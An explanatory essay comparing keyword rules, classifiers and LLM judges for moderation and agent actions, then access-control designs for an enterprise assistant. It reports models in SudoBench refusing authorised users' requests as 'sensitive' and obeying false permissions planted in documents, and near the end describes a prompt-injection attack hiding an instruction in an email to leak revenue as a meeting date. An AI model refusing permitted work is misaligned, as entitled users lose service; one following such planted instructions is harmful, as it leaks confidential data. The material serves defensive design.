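A model may also recognise risky content without applying the policy it was given. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image guardrails by changing the rules so that the same image needed a different verdict. Existing models often spotted the risky content but didn't reliably follow the new rules. A company that edits its policy should therefore check that the model's verdicts change to match.

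### Scores on subtler text

Classifiers tend to do best on test sentences that state the harm plainly. Machlovi and colleagues tested guard models on GPT HateCheck, a set of hate speech examples written by a language model, and on about 263,000 human-labelled texts from ten datasets. They used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe texts. OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard averaged 0.92 on GPT HateCheck. On the human-labelled texts, OpenAI's service scored 0.77, Llama Guard 0.74 and ShieldGemma 0.61. In a separate test of hateful tweets, OpenAI's service and Llama Guard scored about 0.65.

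Some of the texts they missed are subtle. In one joke, the writer claims to have just seen a woman park well and adds, "thats a first for me". The joke contains no offensive words, and Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both let it through.

Other errors may come from the labels. The researchers merged datasets made for different purposes, one of which recorded whether protests involved force. As a result, a tweet reporting that police had fired tear gas while a crowd called for peace counts as unsafe. Llama Guard allowed it, as most companies would want, and the researchers counted this as an error. Their own model, trained on the merged labels, scored 0.89 on the collection but only 0.53 on the hateful tweets. The drop from synthetic to human-written text is probably real, but some of it reflects disagreement about what a filter should block.

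Chrabąszcz and colleagues found similar differences between sets of prompts. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.89 on XSTest, which researchers wrote to check for excessive caution, and 0.54 on ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts to a chatbot.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, including 1,000 chosen at random. People judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe. The researchers gave general-purpose models and specialised guard models Bluesky's full policy, which they compiled from its public rules and those of the moderation service it uses. They also tested Llama Guard 4 with its built-in categories.

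| Results on random posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Mistral's general model | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Bluesky's existing system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
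| Shieldstral | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

The guard models did worse than the general models they were built from, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral's model. Giving Llama Guard 4 Bluesky's policy helped, but it still did much worse than Llama 4 Scout with the same text. Shieldstral caught nearly everything harmful, but it flagged 34% of all random posts. A platform that used it with Bluesky's policy, as the researchers did, would get false alarms on about a third of its acceptable posts. Raising the threshold on Shieldstral's continuous score would reduce these but also lower recall somewhat. Mistral reports that Shieldstral matches or beats open guard models up to seven times its size, which may well be true on Mistral's benchmarks.

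The random sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts, so one post changes recall by nearly four percentage points, and small differences in the table mean little. Many of the posts also included images, and the guard models are meant mainly for conversations with AI systems. The ranking might be different on an office assistant's messages. But the results are a good reason to test a capable general model with a written policy before assuming that a specialised one will do better.

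### Repeatable and predictable

A language model writes an answer by computing a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An LLM judge can therefore give the same text different verdicts at different times. Setting the "temperature" to 0 makes the software take the most probable word every time. Majumdar and colleagues used this setting "for deterministic results". Models such as Shieldstral compute a score directly, with no random choice. Small differences can still arise because computers round intermediate results, and the rounding can depend on what else the server is processing. These differences matter mostly for texts whose scores are close to the threshold.

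If the company removes even those differences, the same text always gets the same verdict, as it does with a rule. But nobody can predict the classifier's verdict on a new message without running it. Someone who knows regular expressions can work out which messages `\bkill\b` will block, but they can't work out from a classifier's seven billion parameters whether it will give the frightening note 0.66 or 0.46.

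The effects of a written policy can be hard to predict, even though people can read it. In the Bluesky test, adding detailed rules to a short list of labels roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. Between 95% and 96% of verdicts stayed the same, because most posts were clearly acceptable or clearly harmful under either version. The changes were concentrated in the difficult cases, which a company most needs to predict.

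Two models can also apply the same policy differently. Given the full policy at temperature 0, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually agreed. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. For example, Gemma 4 labeled a crude sexual insult about Christ as intolerance, while Qwen 3.5 labeled it as rudeness. Two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and often couldn't agree on which model was right, so some of the uncertainty comes from the policy itself. If a company replaces its judge with a newer model, some verdicts will probably change even if the policy stays the same.

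Retraining has a similar effect. Choi and colleagues trained ExpGuard three times on the same data with different random starting points, and its F1 on specialist answers ranged from 0.914 to 0.933. A company that hosts an open-weight model can keep the same version indefinitely. It can also save a few hundred difficult messages with the verdicts it wants, and rerun them whenever it changes the model, policy or threshold. This will reveal changes in the saved cases, but may miss changes in how the filter handles messages worded differently.

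Repeatability also helps people who want to get around the filter. If Ben finds a wording that passes, it will pass every time until the company changes the filter.

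## Rules and models compared on harmful content

When harmful requests are rare, as in the first section's example, even a small false positive rate can produce more wrong blocks than right ones. In an invented example, an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The operator can use a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, or a narrow rule with 40% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate.

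| | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, let through | Acceptable, blocked | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | about 9% |
| Narrow rule | 400 | 600 | about 500 | about 44% |

The classifier stops nearly everything harmful, but more than nine in ten of its blocks affect people who did nothing wrong. That might be tolerable if a block only shows a polite message, but not if it suspends the user's account. A small team could review all 900 of the rule's blocks and would find nearly half of them justified, but 600 harmful requests would have reached the model.

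The classifier stops 550 more harmful requests than the rule but also blocks about 9,490 more acceptable ones, or roughly 17 for each additional harmful request stopped. It is therefore the better choice if missing a harmful request does more than about 17 times as much damage as blocking an acceptable one. That is probably the case for requests for help making a poison, but probably not for requests for rude jokes.

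For any mix of requests, precision is *rh* / (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*)), where *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate. The classifier reaches 50% precision only when about 1% of requests are harmful, ten times the share in the example.

Few tests are large enough to measure such low false positive rates. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 classifiers and LLM judges. Qwen3Guard detected the most harmful prompts, 94.9%, and blocked none of the 300 acceptable ones. But a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable prompts would have about a 5% chance of blocking none in a sample of 300. In the example above, the difference between 0% and 1% is about 10,000 wrongly blocked requests. The test also left out borderline prompts, which cause many of the errors in practice.

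### Rules against judges on agent actions

Two reports by Chenglin Yang, an independent researcher, compare pattern rules with LLM judges on the same labelled examples. The examples are actions that AI agents propose, such as deleting a file or querying a database, rather than chat requests. Commands have a more regular form than conversation, so rules probably do better on these examples than they would on Ben's messages.

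Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, presents a system that allows an action, allows it with a warning, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. Yang counts a false positive when a harmless action gets anything except a plain "allow", and a miss when a dangerous one goes through, with or without a warning. These are the results on 300 actions:

| Check | Accuracy | False positive rate | Miss rate | Median time |
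| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 simple patterns | 49.3% | 0.0% | 88.4% | 0.05 ms |
| AgentTrust's 170 rules | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.72 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 82.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1,345 ms |
| NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, using DeepSeek-V3 | 44.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 3,558 ms |
| 170 rules plus DeepSeek-V3 | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1,461 ms |

The short list of patterns raised no false alarms but missed nearly nine in ten dangerous actions. The longer set of rules was more accurate than the judge and took about a thousandth of the time. However, Yang had used these 300 actions while developing the rules, which gave the rules an advantage.

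NeMo Guardrails flagged almost every harmless action, while the plain judge, using the same language model, flagged 7.5%. Yang points out that the NeMo check was designed for chatbots. Yang also wrote the prompt for it, and a different prompt might have done better. Either way, the error rate of an "LLM judge" depends on the prompt and the surrounding software as well as the model.

In the last row, the judge reviewed every action that the rules hadn't blocked, and the stricter verdict applied. This reduced misses from 5.4% to 0.8% but raised false positives from 2.3% to 9.0%. DeepSeek-V3 flagged routine commands, such as copying files to a test server, because it had no information about what was normal for the project.

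A month later, in a second report titled *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) tested the rules on 189 new actions, which a second person had relabelled without seeing the original labels. The "familiar" actions in this table are 630 actions from the first report. Yang had added rules after seeing which of those the earlier rules missed.

| | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, new | False positives, familiar | False positives, new | Misses, familiar | Misses, new |
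| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | 95.4% | 48.1% | 2.1% | 22.4% | 6.1% | 52.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 85.2% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.7% | 84.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 83.6% | 19.7% | 6.9% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek | 87.1% | 69.8% | 1.6% | 31.0% | 8.1% | 5.7% |

No model judge was as accurate as the rules on the familiar actions. On the new ones, the rules missed more than half of the dangerous actions and flagged more than a fifth of the harmless ones, while the three strongest judges stayed above 83% accuracy. The new set is small, with only 58 harmless actions judging by its percentages, so the false positive rates of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 differ by just one action. But the gap between the rules and the strongest judges is far too large to be due to chance.

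Yang attributes the gap to differences in the kind of threat. Some dangerous commands have a fixed signature, such as `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything on a computer. Others are dangerous because of the intent behind them. A command that sends data to an outside server may be routine monitoring or theft, and the two can look almost the same.

Yang wrote more rules, using separate examples of the same kinds of threat, to test whether the original set was simply incomplete. Accuracy on the new actions rose from 48% to 56%, and misses fell from 52.9% to 33.3% with no increase in false positives. But accuracy did not change for actions involving databases, monitoring or software packages. Yang concludes that no number of rules can handle threats that depend on intent.

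The results support a weaker conclusion, because rules can evidently catch some threats that depend on intent. Yang's table also puts network traffic and automated software builds in this group, and the extra rules improved accuracy there by 13 and 12 percentage points. The judge still did much better in every intent-dependent category. But no check, including the judge, can separate some harmful actions from harmless ones by the command alone. In Yang's example, an engineer reads a stored password to fix a fault, and a thief reads it with exactly the same command. Telling them apart would take more information, such as the task the agent was given.

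The second report also describes a way to avoid the rise in false positives on familiar actions. When Sonnet 4.6 could overrule the rules only to make a verdict stricter, and only when it was confident, misses fell from 6.1% to 0.9% and false positives stayed at 2.1%. Yang had to set the confidence threshold by hand for each provider. On the new actions, this arrangement was only about 78% accurate, less accurate than a judge alone, because it kept the rules' false positives.

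### Comparisons on people's own words

Studies that run a word list and a language model on the same human messages are less common. One of them favours the list. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* tested both on 171,468 entries typed by 22 teenagers. Trained raters had marked 749 entries, or 0.44%, as suicide-related. (An application would use such a check to offer help, not to block the teenager.)

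The word list and GPT-4o mini each found 86% of these entries. The list's precision was 57%, while the model's F1 of 0.51 implies a precision of about 36%. At those precisions, the list raised roughly 490 false alarms and the model roughly 1,130. Both have false positive rates below 1%, so they would look almost equally good on a metric that ignores how rare these entries are.

The researchers adapted the list from older lists for crisis services to fit how teenagers write, and they tested it on entries they hadn't used to build it. GPT-4o mini is a small, older model, and a current one might well outperform the list. Still, a carefully made list can compete with a model when people tend to express something in a limited number of ways.

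Hate speech is harder to capture in a list. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets through AutoMod, the chat filter of the streaming site Twitch. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments and flagged 16% of the acceptable ones. On two datasets of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation more than slurs, it caught only 6% to 7%.

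Twitch describes AutoMod as machine learning, but in tests it behaved much like a word list. When researchers replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had missed, it caught all of them. They also had GPT-4o write harmless sentences that used sensitive words, for example to teach or encourage people. AutoMod flagged 98.5% of these at its strictest setting and 89.5% at a middle one. Language models given Twitch's written guidelines did better than AutoMod on the hate speech datasets.

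General language models still miss much of the toxicity in ordinary comments. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) tested six models on 60,668 comments from the public Civil Comments dataset. The models caught 30% to 38% of the comments labelled toxic and wrongly flagged 5% to 6% of the rest. People often disagree about whether a comment is toxic, so some of these errors reflect disputes about the labels. But the share caught is far below the 93% to 95% that the leading systems reached on Waibl and colleagues' clear-cut prompts, and a company's own messages are likely to include many unclear ones.

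### Are rules precise and models flexible?

*Foundation Models as Guardrails*, by Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, describes rule-based filters as fast and easy to interpret, but often unable to take account of context or recognise paraphrases. This is more careful than the common summary that rules are precise and models are flexible.

A rule is precise only if people choose its patterns well. Yang's 50 patterns flagged no harmless actions, while the larger rule set flagged 22.4% of new harmless actions. A rule that blocks every request containing "kill" could easily do worse among programmers, who use the word to mean stopping a process.

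Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, describe a way to find the precise entries in a long list. They had collected about 20,000 keywords for a filter in educational software, and blocking every match would have caused too many false positives. So they scored each word *w* by comparing the odds of finding it in unsafe texts with the odds of finding it in safe ones:

*S(w)* = [(*U* + 1) / (*U′* + 1)] / [(*V* + 1) / (*V′* + 1)]

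Here *U* is the number of unsafe texts that contain the word and *U′* the number that don't, while *V* and *V′* are the same counts for safe texts. Adding 1 avoids division by zero. In an invented example with 1,000 texts of each kind, "kill" appears in 60 unsafe and 30 safe texts, so it scores about 2. A threatening phrase that appears in 40 unsafe texts and no safe ones scores about 43, even though fewer unsafe texts contain it. The researchers' system blocks a question outright only if it contains one of the highest-scoring words.

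Models can also be precise. *CoPE* (2025) tested models on hate speech, sexual content and other categories. GPT-4o's precision was between 91% and 100%, but its recall ranged from 93% down to 17%, so in some categories it missed as much as a narrow rule would. *Moderating Harm* (2025) gave three models the same prompt and the same YouTube comments. Claude had a precision of 92% and a recall of 72%, while Gemini had 77% and 88%. An operator can therefore change the balance between precision and recall by switching models.

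Adjusting a model to its task can reduce both false positives and missed violations. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), an unadjusted model flagged 85 of 238 harmless questions about compliance, while the researchers' calibrated system flagged one. The share of violations missed also fell, from 15% to under 2%. With a weaker classifier, though, keeping false positives low can mean missing most harmful prompts. When Choi and colleagues allowed Llama Guard 2 to block 1% of acceptable prompts in finance, medicine and law, it caught only 22.7% of the harmful ones.

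Models are not always flexible, because they can learn to react to surface features. The unadjusted model in *COGNIT-Guard* kept giving high risk scores to texts with sensitive keywords even when the researchers reworded those texts as innocent questions. Waibl and colleagues placed harmless requests inside wording typical of jailbreaks. The median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of these requests, compared with 14.2% for general language models. The specialised detectors seem to have learned to recognise jailbreak wording more than harmful requests.

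Models also flag harmless text. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) examined harmless comments that GPT-4o had labeled toxic. Comments with offensive words were more likely to be mislabeled, but about half of the false positives contained no such words. A user appealing one of those blocks couldn't point to the word that caused it.

Some newer guardrails handle harmless prompts that contain dangerous-sounding words well. The system in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include questions like Ben's about killing a process. The system had not been trained on XSTest.

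Determined users get past both rules and models. A good model's clearest advantage is that it can catch harmful wording nobody anticipated, as the strong judges did on Yang's new actions. A rule's advantage is that its author can work out in advance exactly what it will block.

### Speed and cost

Rules are much faster than models. The times below come from Yang's first report and from Waibl and colleagues. Because the hardware and texts vary, only large differences in time are meaningful.

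| Check | Time per check | Cost per million checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 patterns | 0.05 ms | No model fee |
| 170 rules | 1.72 ms | No model fee |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 190 ms | $129, or $4 in batches |
| Ministral, 3 billion parameters | 430 ms | $29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 720 ms | $64 |
| GPT-5.2, checking answers | 1,120 ms | $950 |

The cheapest model is sometimes a larger or more general one. Qwen3Guard costs $129 per million prompts on a rented graphics processor if it processes them one at a time, but about $4 if it processes many together. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, specialised classifiers were typically about five times as fast as general models at content moderation, and the best of each kind caught about the same share of harmful text.

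Prices differ even more between general models. *Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (2025) measured the cost of checking one 1,000-byte message, which scales to about $35 per million messages for Gemma 3 27B, $690 for GPT-4.1 and $4,450 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 took 0.6 seconds on average and Claude Sonnet 4 took 13. These models are more than a year old, but there is still a similar choice between small models and large ones that reason before answering. According to *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for moderation under changing rules, mid-sized models can handle most routine traffic.

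For many companies, errors will cost more than the model fee. In the example at the start of this section, the classifier wrongly blocks 9,990 requests. If one user in ten complains and each complaint takes five minutes to handle, staff spend about 83 hours on them. A model that costs $100 less but has twice the false positive rate would add about 83 more hours of staff time, which would cost more than the $100 saved.

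Delay matters more than money where users are waiting or an agent takes several actions per second. If a company runs its checks at the same time, the total delay is that of the slowest check, so a rule that runs alongside a model adds almost no delay. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's guardrail system, which runs its checks this way.

### Explaining a block and changing the policy

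When a rule blocks a message, the company can tell the user which pattern the message matched, and an auditor can rerun the rule to confirm it. AgentTrust, for instance, reports the identifier of every rule that an action triggered. This explains how the block happened but not whether it was reasonable. A rule might block a programmer's harmless question about how to kill a process because it contains the word "kill".

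A classifier usually returns a category and a score. Some also show which text was flagged, as AutoMod does for moderators. An LLM judge can write a full explanation, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that such explanations help auditors in fields like healthcare, where the law may require decisions to be open to inspection. But the explanation is also generated text, and it may not describe what produced the verdict. A company that expects audits should save the input, the score, the policy and the exact model version so that auditors can at least repeat the check.

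Changing one rule takes minutes, but keeping a set of rules up to date takes much longer, and the returns from adding more rules can fall quickly. As AgentTrust grew from 22 rules to 68, then 86, then 170, its accuracy on the 300 actions from the first report went from 44.3% to 94.0%, then 97.7%, then 97.0%. These figures include a few extra rules that fit the test examples. The last 84 rules brought no gain on that test, and the full set still did badly on the new actions.

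An operator can edit an LLM judge's written policy as quickly as a rule, but the edit may also change verdicts unintentionally, so it needs more testing than a new entry in a word list. A classifier with fixed categories is the slowest to change because it needs retraining. Even when the policy stays the same, the way people write changes, so IBM periodically updates its classifiers with data from real use, a small part of which people check. Upkeep still takes work, but the work shifts from writing patterns to labelling examples.

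### Languages and groups of people

A company with a Berlin office needs a separate German word list for its rules, whereas a model can often judge a German threat without one. But the model's error rates may be quite different in German. *Moderating Harm* found that all three of its models had trouble with slang that mixes languages, and Fei and colleagues expect their classifier to struggle with multilingual text. Shukla and colleagues tested only English. The company should measure both error rates on German messages before relying on English results.

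Error rates also vary with the group of people the content is about. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. The services often treated words for groups, such as "black", as signs of hate. They blocked too much content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including replies that argued against hate speech. They also missed implicit hate that contained no such words, especially against LGBTQIA+ people.

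Word lists can be just as uneven. In the Twitch experiment, some comments disappeared before they reached AutoMod, and the researchers believe a hidden blocklist removed them. It caught 54.8% of hateful comments about sexuality and gender, 22.0% of those about race, ethnicity and religion, 6.1% of those about disability and 1.5% of the misogynistic ones. A list protects people best when the abuse against them uses well-known slurs that the list includes.

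These two audits sort texts by the group they are about, not by who wrote them. Members of a group may be more likely to discuss it, and they are usually the ones who use a reclaimed slur (an insult that a group has adopted for itself). The services in *Lost in Moderation* often blocked such uses, so a filter may block the people it is meant to protect more often than it blocks others. A person's job can have a similar effect. Ana handles discrimination complaints, so her messages quote insults and mention religion or race far more often than Ben's. A filter with a 1% false positive rate across the company could block a much larger share of her messages.

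## Permissions: deciding by who is asking

HR decided who may read the layoffs plan when it saved the file, long before Ben typed his question. A program that enforces this decision doesn't have to interpret any text. It evaluates a function with three inputs:

allow(*user*, *document*, *action*) = yes or no

For the plan, allow(Ana, plan, read) is yes and allow(Ben, plan, read) is no. The action is a separate input because someone who may read a file isn't always allowed to edit or delete it.

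*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes authentication, which establishes who the user is, from authorization, the decision to permit or deny access. Ben can type "I'm Ana from HR" into the chat, so the program should take his identity from his login session, never from his message. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) recommends identifying users by their fixed ID in the company's user directory, because email addresses and display names change.

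The program also needs an identifier for the document. The question "Which teams lose people in the spring?" doesn't name a file, so the program can't evaluate the function until a search finds the plan.

The record of permissions also has to be current. In *Zanzibar*, Pang, Cáceres and colleagues describe a failure they call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Ana removes Ben from the list of people who can open a folder, and a colleague then adds the layoffs plan to the folder. If the check uses a copy of the list from before the removal, Ben can read the plan. Google's system, Zanzibar, prevents this by storing a timestamp with each version of a document and never checking that version against permissions older than the timestamp.

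### Four ways to record permissions

Companies record permissions in several ways. The differences matter most when something changes, for example when Ana moves from HR to Finance.

| Kind of control | What the company records | When Ana moves to Finance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access control list (ACL) | The plan's list of readers includes Ana | Someone removes her from the list of every HR file |
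| Role-based (RBAC) | The role "HR officer" may read the plan, and Ana has that role | An administrator takes the role away |
| Attribute-based (ABAC) | Users whose department is HR may read documents of the type "staffing plan" | Her department changes in the directory |
| Relationship-based | Ana belongs to the HR group, the group can view the Staffing folder, and the plan is in that folder | An administrator removes her from the group |

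Ben gets nothing under any of the four, because he isn't on the list, doesn't have the role, works in the wrong department and has no chain of relationships leading to the plan.

An access control list (ACL) is the simplest method to understand, but each file needs its own list. Hu and colleagues warn that users accumulate privileges when nobody removes old entries. Listing groups as well as individuals reduces the work of maintaining the lists, and using roles reduces it further.

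Roles become awkward when access depends on several facts at once. Suppose HR wants only its Berlin staff who have completed privacy training to read the plan. A company with six departments, four offices and two training statuses could need up to 48 roles to cover every combination, a problem known as "role explosion". With attribute-based control, one rule with three conditions is enough, and it can also consider circumstances such as the time of day. But the rule depends on accurate attributes, so if somebody tags the plan as a newsletter, the rule for staffing plans no longer protects it.

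Relationship-based control suits files in nested folders and people in nested groups. To check Ana's request, the program follows the links from the plan to its folder, from the folder to the HR group and from the group to Ana. Google uses Zanzibar for Drive, YouTube and many other services. It stores more than two trillion ACLs and answers over 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds, so a permission check usually adds far less delay than a guard model. Speed matters because one page of search results can require hundreds of checks. Smaller organisations can use the same design with open-source software such as OpenFGA. According to OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?*, such a system can also list all the objects to which a user has a given relation, which is useful for search.

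### Why a text filter can't decide

A filter that checks only text can't replace any of these records. It has to treat "Summarise the layoffs plan" the same way whether Ana or Ben sends it, so it either blocks Ana, who has permission, or allows Ben, who doesn't.

Adding randomness to the filter doesn't solve the problem. If the filter lets the sentence through with probability *q*, independently each time, it treats both people correctly with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%.

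*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models from spring 2026 on 135 pairs of cases. In each pair, an agent had to carry out a request in one case and refuse the identical request in the other, because the user's permissions or the source of the instruction had changed. When the models had no information about the change, they got both cases right in only 5.8% of pairs. They got both wrong in 4.7%, refusing the authorised request and carrying out the unauthorised one. Chance would produce about equal numbers of each, since the models had no way to tell the cases apart. In 55.2% of pairs, they did what the user asked both times.

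The server already knows who wrote each message, so a filter doesn't need to infer it from writing style. Ana probably uses more HR vocabulary than Ben, so a filter could do better than chance by using style, but Ben could learn to write like Ana.

A better objection is that the application could tell a model who the user is. If the prompt includes "The user is Ben, an engineer, who may not read HR files", the two requests are no longer identical and the argument above doesn't apply. On the pairs where only the user's permissions differed, listing those permissions in the prompt raised the average score from 4.9% to 51.8%.

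That still leaves nearly half the pairs wrong. Some models refused authorised users because the material seemed sensitive ("this is HR data"), and some obeyed false permissions that the researchers had planted in a document. Newer models may well do better, but there is little reason to use one for a decision like Ben's, because software that can give the model a verified identity and an accurate list of permissions can look up the answer itself.

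A permission check can keep the plan from Ben, but it can't make an overcautious model summarise it for Ana. Siu and colleagues calculated that if software blocked every unauthorised action, the models with full information would still get only 63% of pairs right, because they failed to carry out the authorised request in the rest.

### Whose account does the search use?

A company can keep accurate permission records and still look up the wrong user. Suppose Ben logs in and the server verifies his identity. The server then searches the document store using its own service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. This account can read everything because the assistant also has to work for HR. The store evaluates allow(assistant, plan, read) instead of allow(Ben, plan, read), gets yes and returns the plan.

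OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes almost exactly this mistake, in which an extension meant to read the current user's documents connects through a privileged account that can open everyone's. A company takes a similar shortcut when it gives an application permission to read every site in its SharePoint document system, which Microsoft calls a common "anti-pattern". The mistake is easy to make because one powerful account is simpler to set up than many limited ones, and a developer who tests the assistant with Ana's questions will see correct answers.

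Ready-made agent software often leaves this check to the developer. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three widely used toolkits and found that by default they control which tools an agent can use, but not whether a particular call is permitted. An agent with a file-reading tool could request any file the tool can reach. Siu and colleagues examined four related open-source systems that connect agents to chat channels and tools. None passed the model a stable user ID or a list of the user's permissions, and the researchers found no check that compared a tool call with what the user may do. The security policy of one of them, OpenClaw, assumes a personal assistant with a single trusted operator. That assumption is reasonable on one person's laptop but not for an assistant that Ana and Ben share.

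The server can fix the search by passing on Ben's identity. It obtains a token that lets it act on Ben's behalf, and the document store applies Ben's permissions to the request. If one agent hands work to another, each step has to keep the link to Ben. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires that every program in the chain can trace its authority back to a grant by a human.

The server can instead keep its service account and add Ben's ID and groups to each search as a filter. Microsoft's engineers did this for a customer and limited the account to sites that an administrator had individually approved. If a programmer forgets the filter, the search returns everything the service account can read, whereas forgetting to pass on Ben's token in the other design should cause an error, because the store has no user to authorise.

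### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with broad permissions that misuses them on behalf of someone with narrower ones. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, had permission to write to its own directory so that it could save usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

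*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the problem by four conditions: the user lacks a right, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the right as a result. All four hold when Ben asks the assistant with the broad service account about the spring.

Hardy considered having the compiler reject certain file names. But some users might have a good reason to write to that directory, and someone would have to update the list whenever a new sensitive file appeared. A blocklist entry for "layoffs plan" has the same faults. It stops Ana and doesn't cover next month's plan.

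Hardy also argued that access lists don't solve the problem. The system at Tymshare did check permissions, and the compiler had the right to write to the billing file. But the compiler had two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's preferred solution was a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. To have the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for that file, which the user didn't have. A token limited to Ben's rights works similarly, because the assistant can't use it to open anything that Ben couldn't open himself.

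*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can receive the harmful request inside a document, an email or a tool's response. The agent may then act for a stranger with its legitimate user's rights, and passing on the user's identity won't prevent this.

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind on an email assistant. The attacker sends a friendly message proposing a meeting, with a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue in millions and use that number as the day of the month. The recipient asks the assistant to draft a reply. It finds the figure, $7 million, in her mailbox and proposes 7 May. She sees nothing odd in the draft and sends it. An output filter would probably miss the leak too, because no one could recognise the date as financial information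 without knowing the code.

The Microsoft researchers conclude that the assistant should check the permissions of everyone involved, not just the person using it. If Ana asks for a reply to Ben, the assistant may use a passage only if allow(Ana, passage, read) and allow(Ben, passage, read) are both yes. Otherwise it must ask Ana for consent or, if it sends messages without her review, leave the passage out. Some drafts will be less useful, but without Ana's consent the hidden instruction can no longer bring in anything Ben couldn't already read.

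### Documents used in training

All these checks require a specific document. If the company fine-tunes a model on its files (trains an existing model further on them), the layoffs plan influences a huge number of parameters, none of which is labeled with the plan's ID. When Ben then asks about the spring, the model may answer without opening any file, so the program has no document to pass to allow(*user*, *document*, *action*).

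Bhatt and colleagues note that such a model can reveal confidential material by paraphrasing it. Data loss prevention (DLP) software, which looks for recognisably sensitive data, can't determine whether an answer to Ben came from a document he isn't allowed to read. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record affects the model, is also a poor fit. News of the layoffs may be spread over dozens of files and emails, and protecting all of them together would make the model much less useful.

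The company can still decide who may use the model as a whole. Bhatt and colleagues' rule is that a user may have a fine-tuned model only if that user may read every document in its training data. Here is an invented example with a third employee, Carla, who also works in HR:

| | Ana | Carla | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salary file | Yes | No | No |
| Layoffs plan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Staff handbook | Yes | Yes | Yes |

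A model trained on all three documents can serve only Ana. A model trained without the salary file can also serve Carla, and one trained only on the handbook can serve everyone. The researchers look for the combination of documents and users that covers the most "yes" cells. Here, that is the plan and the handbook for Ana and Carla, which covers four cells. Finding the best combination is computationally hard for a large company, so they use a shortcut that starts from the company's existing access lists. Microsoft offers a version of this method in its Copilot Tuning product.

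A company could also train several models. Özgür and Uygun (2024), in *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications*, propose a separate expert model for each combination of role and clearance level, or 20 models for four roles and five levels. *SEQR* (2025) describes a variant that needs fewer resources, with one shared model and a small add-on (an adapter) trained for each group of documents. When Ben logs in, the software loads only the adapters he may use. This brings back a permission check when a question is asked, but the check applies to whole groups of documents, so the same people must be allowed to read every document in a group.

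Retrieval avoids most of this because the plan remains a separate file with its own ID, so the program can check permissions each time somebody asks. If Ana leaves HR on Friday, an administrator can remove her from the group, and her searches will stop returning the plan once the search system has been updated. If the company had fine-tuned a model on the plan and the handbook instead, it would have to remove her access to the whole model, including what it learned from the handbook.

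## Enforcing permissions when documents are searched

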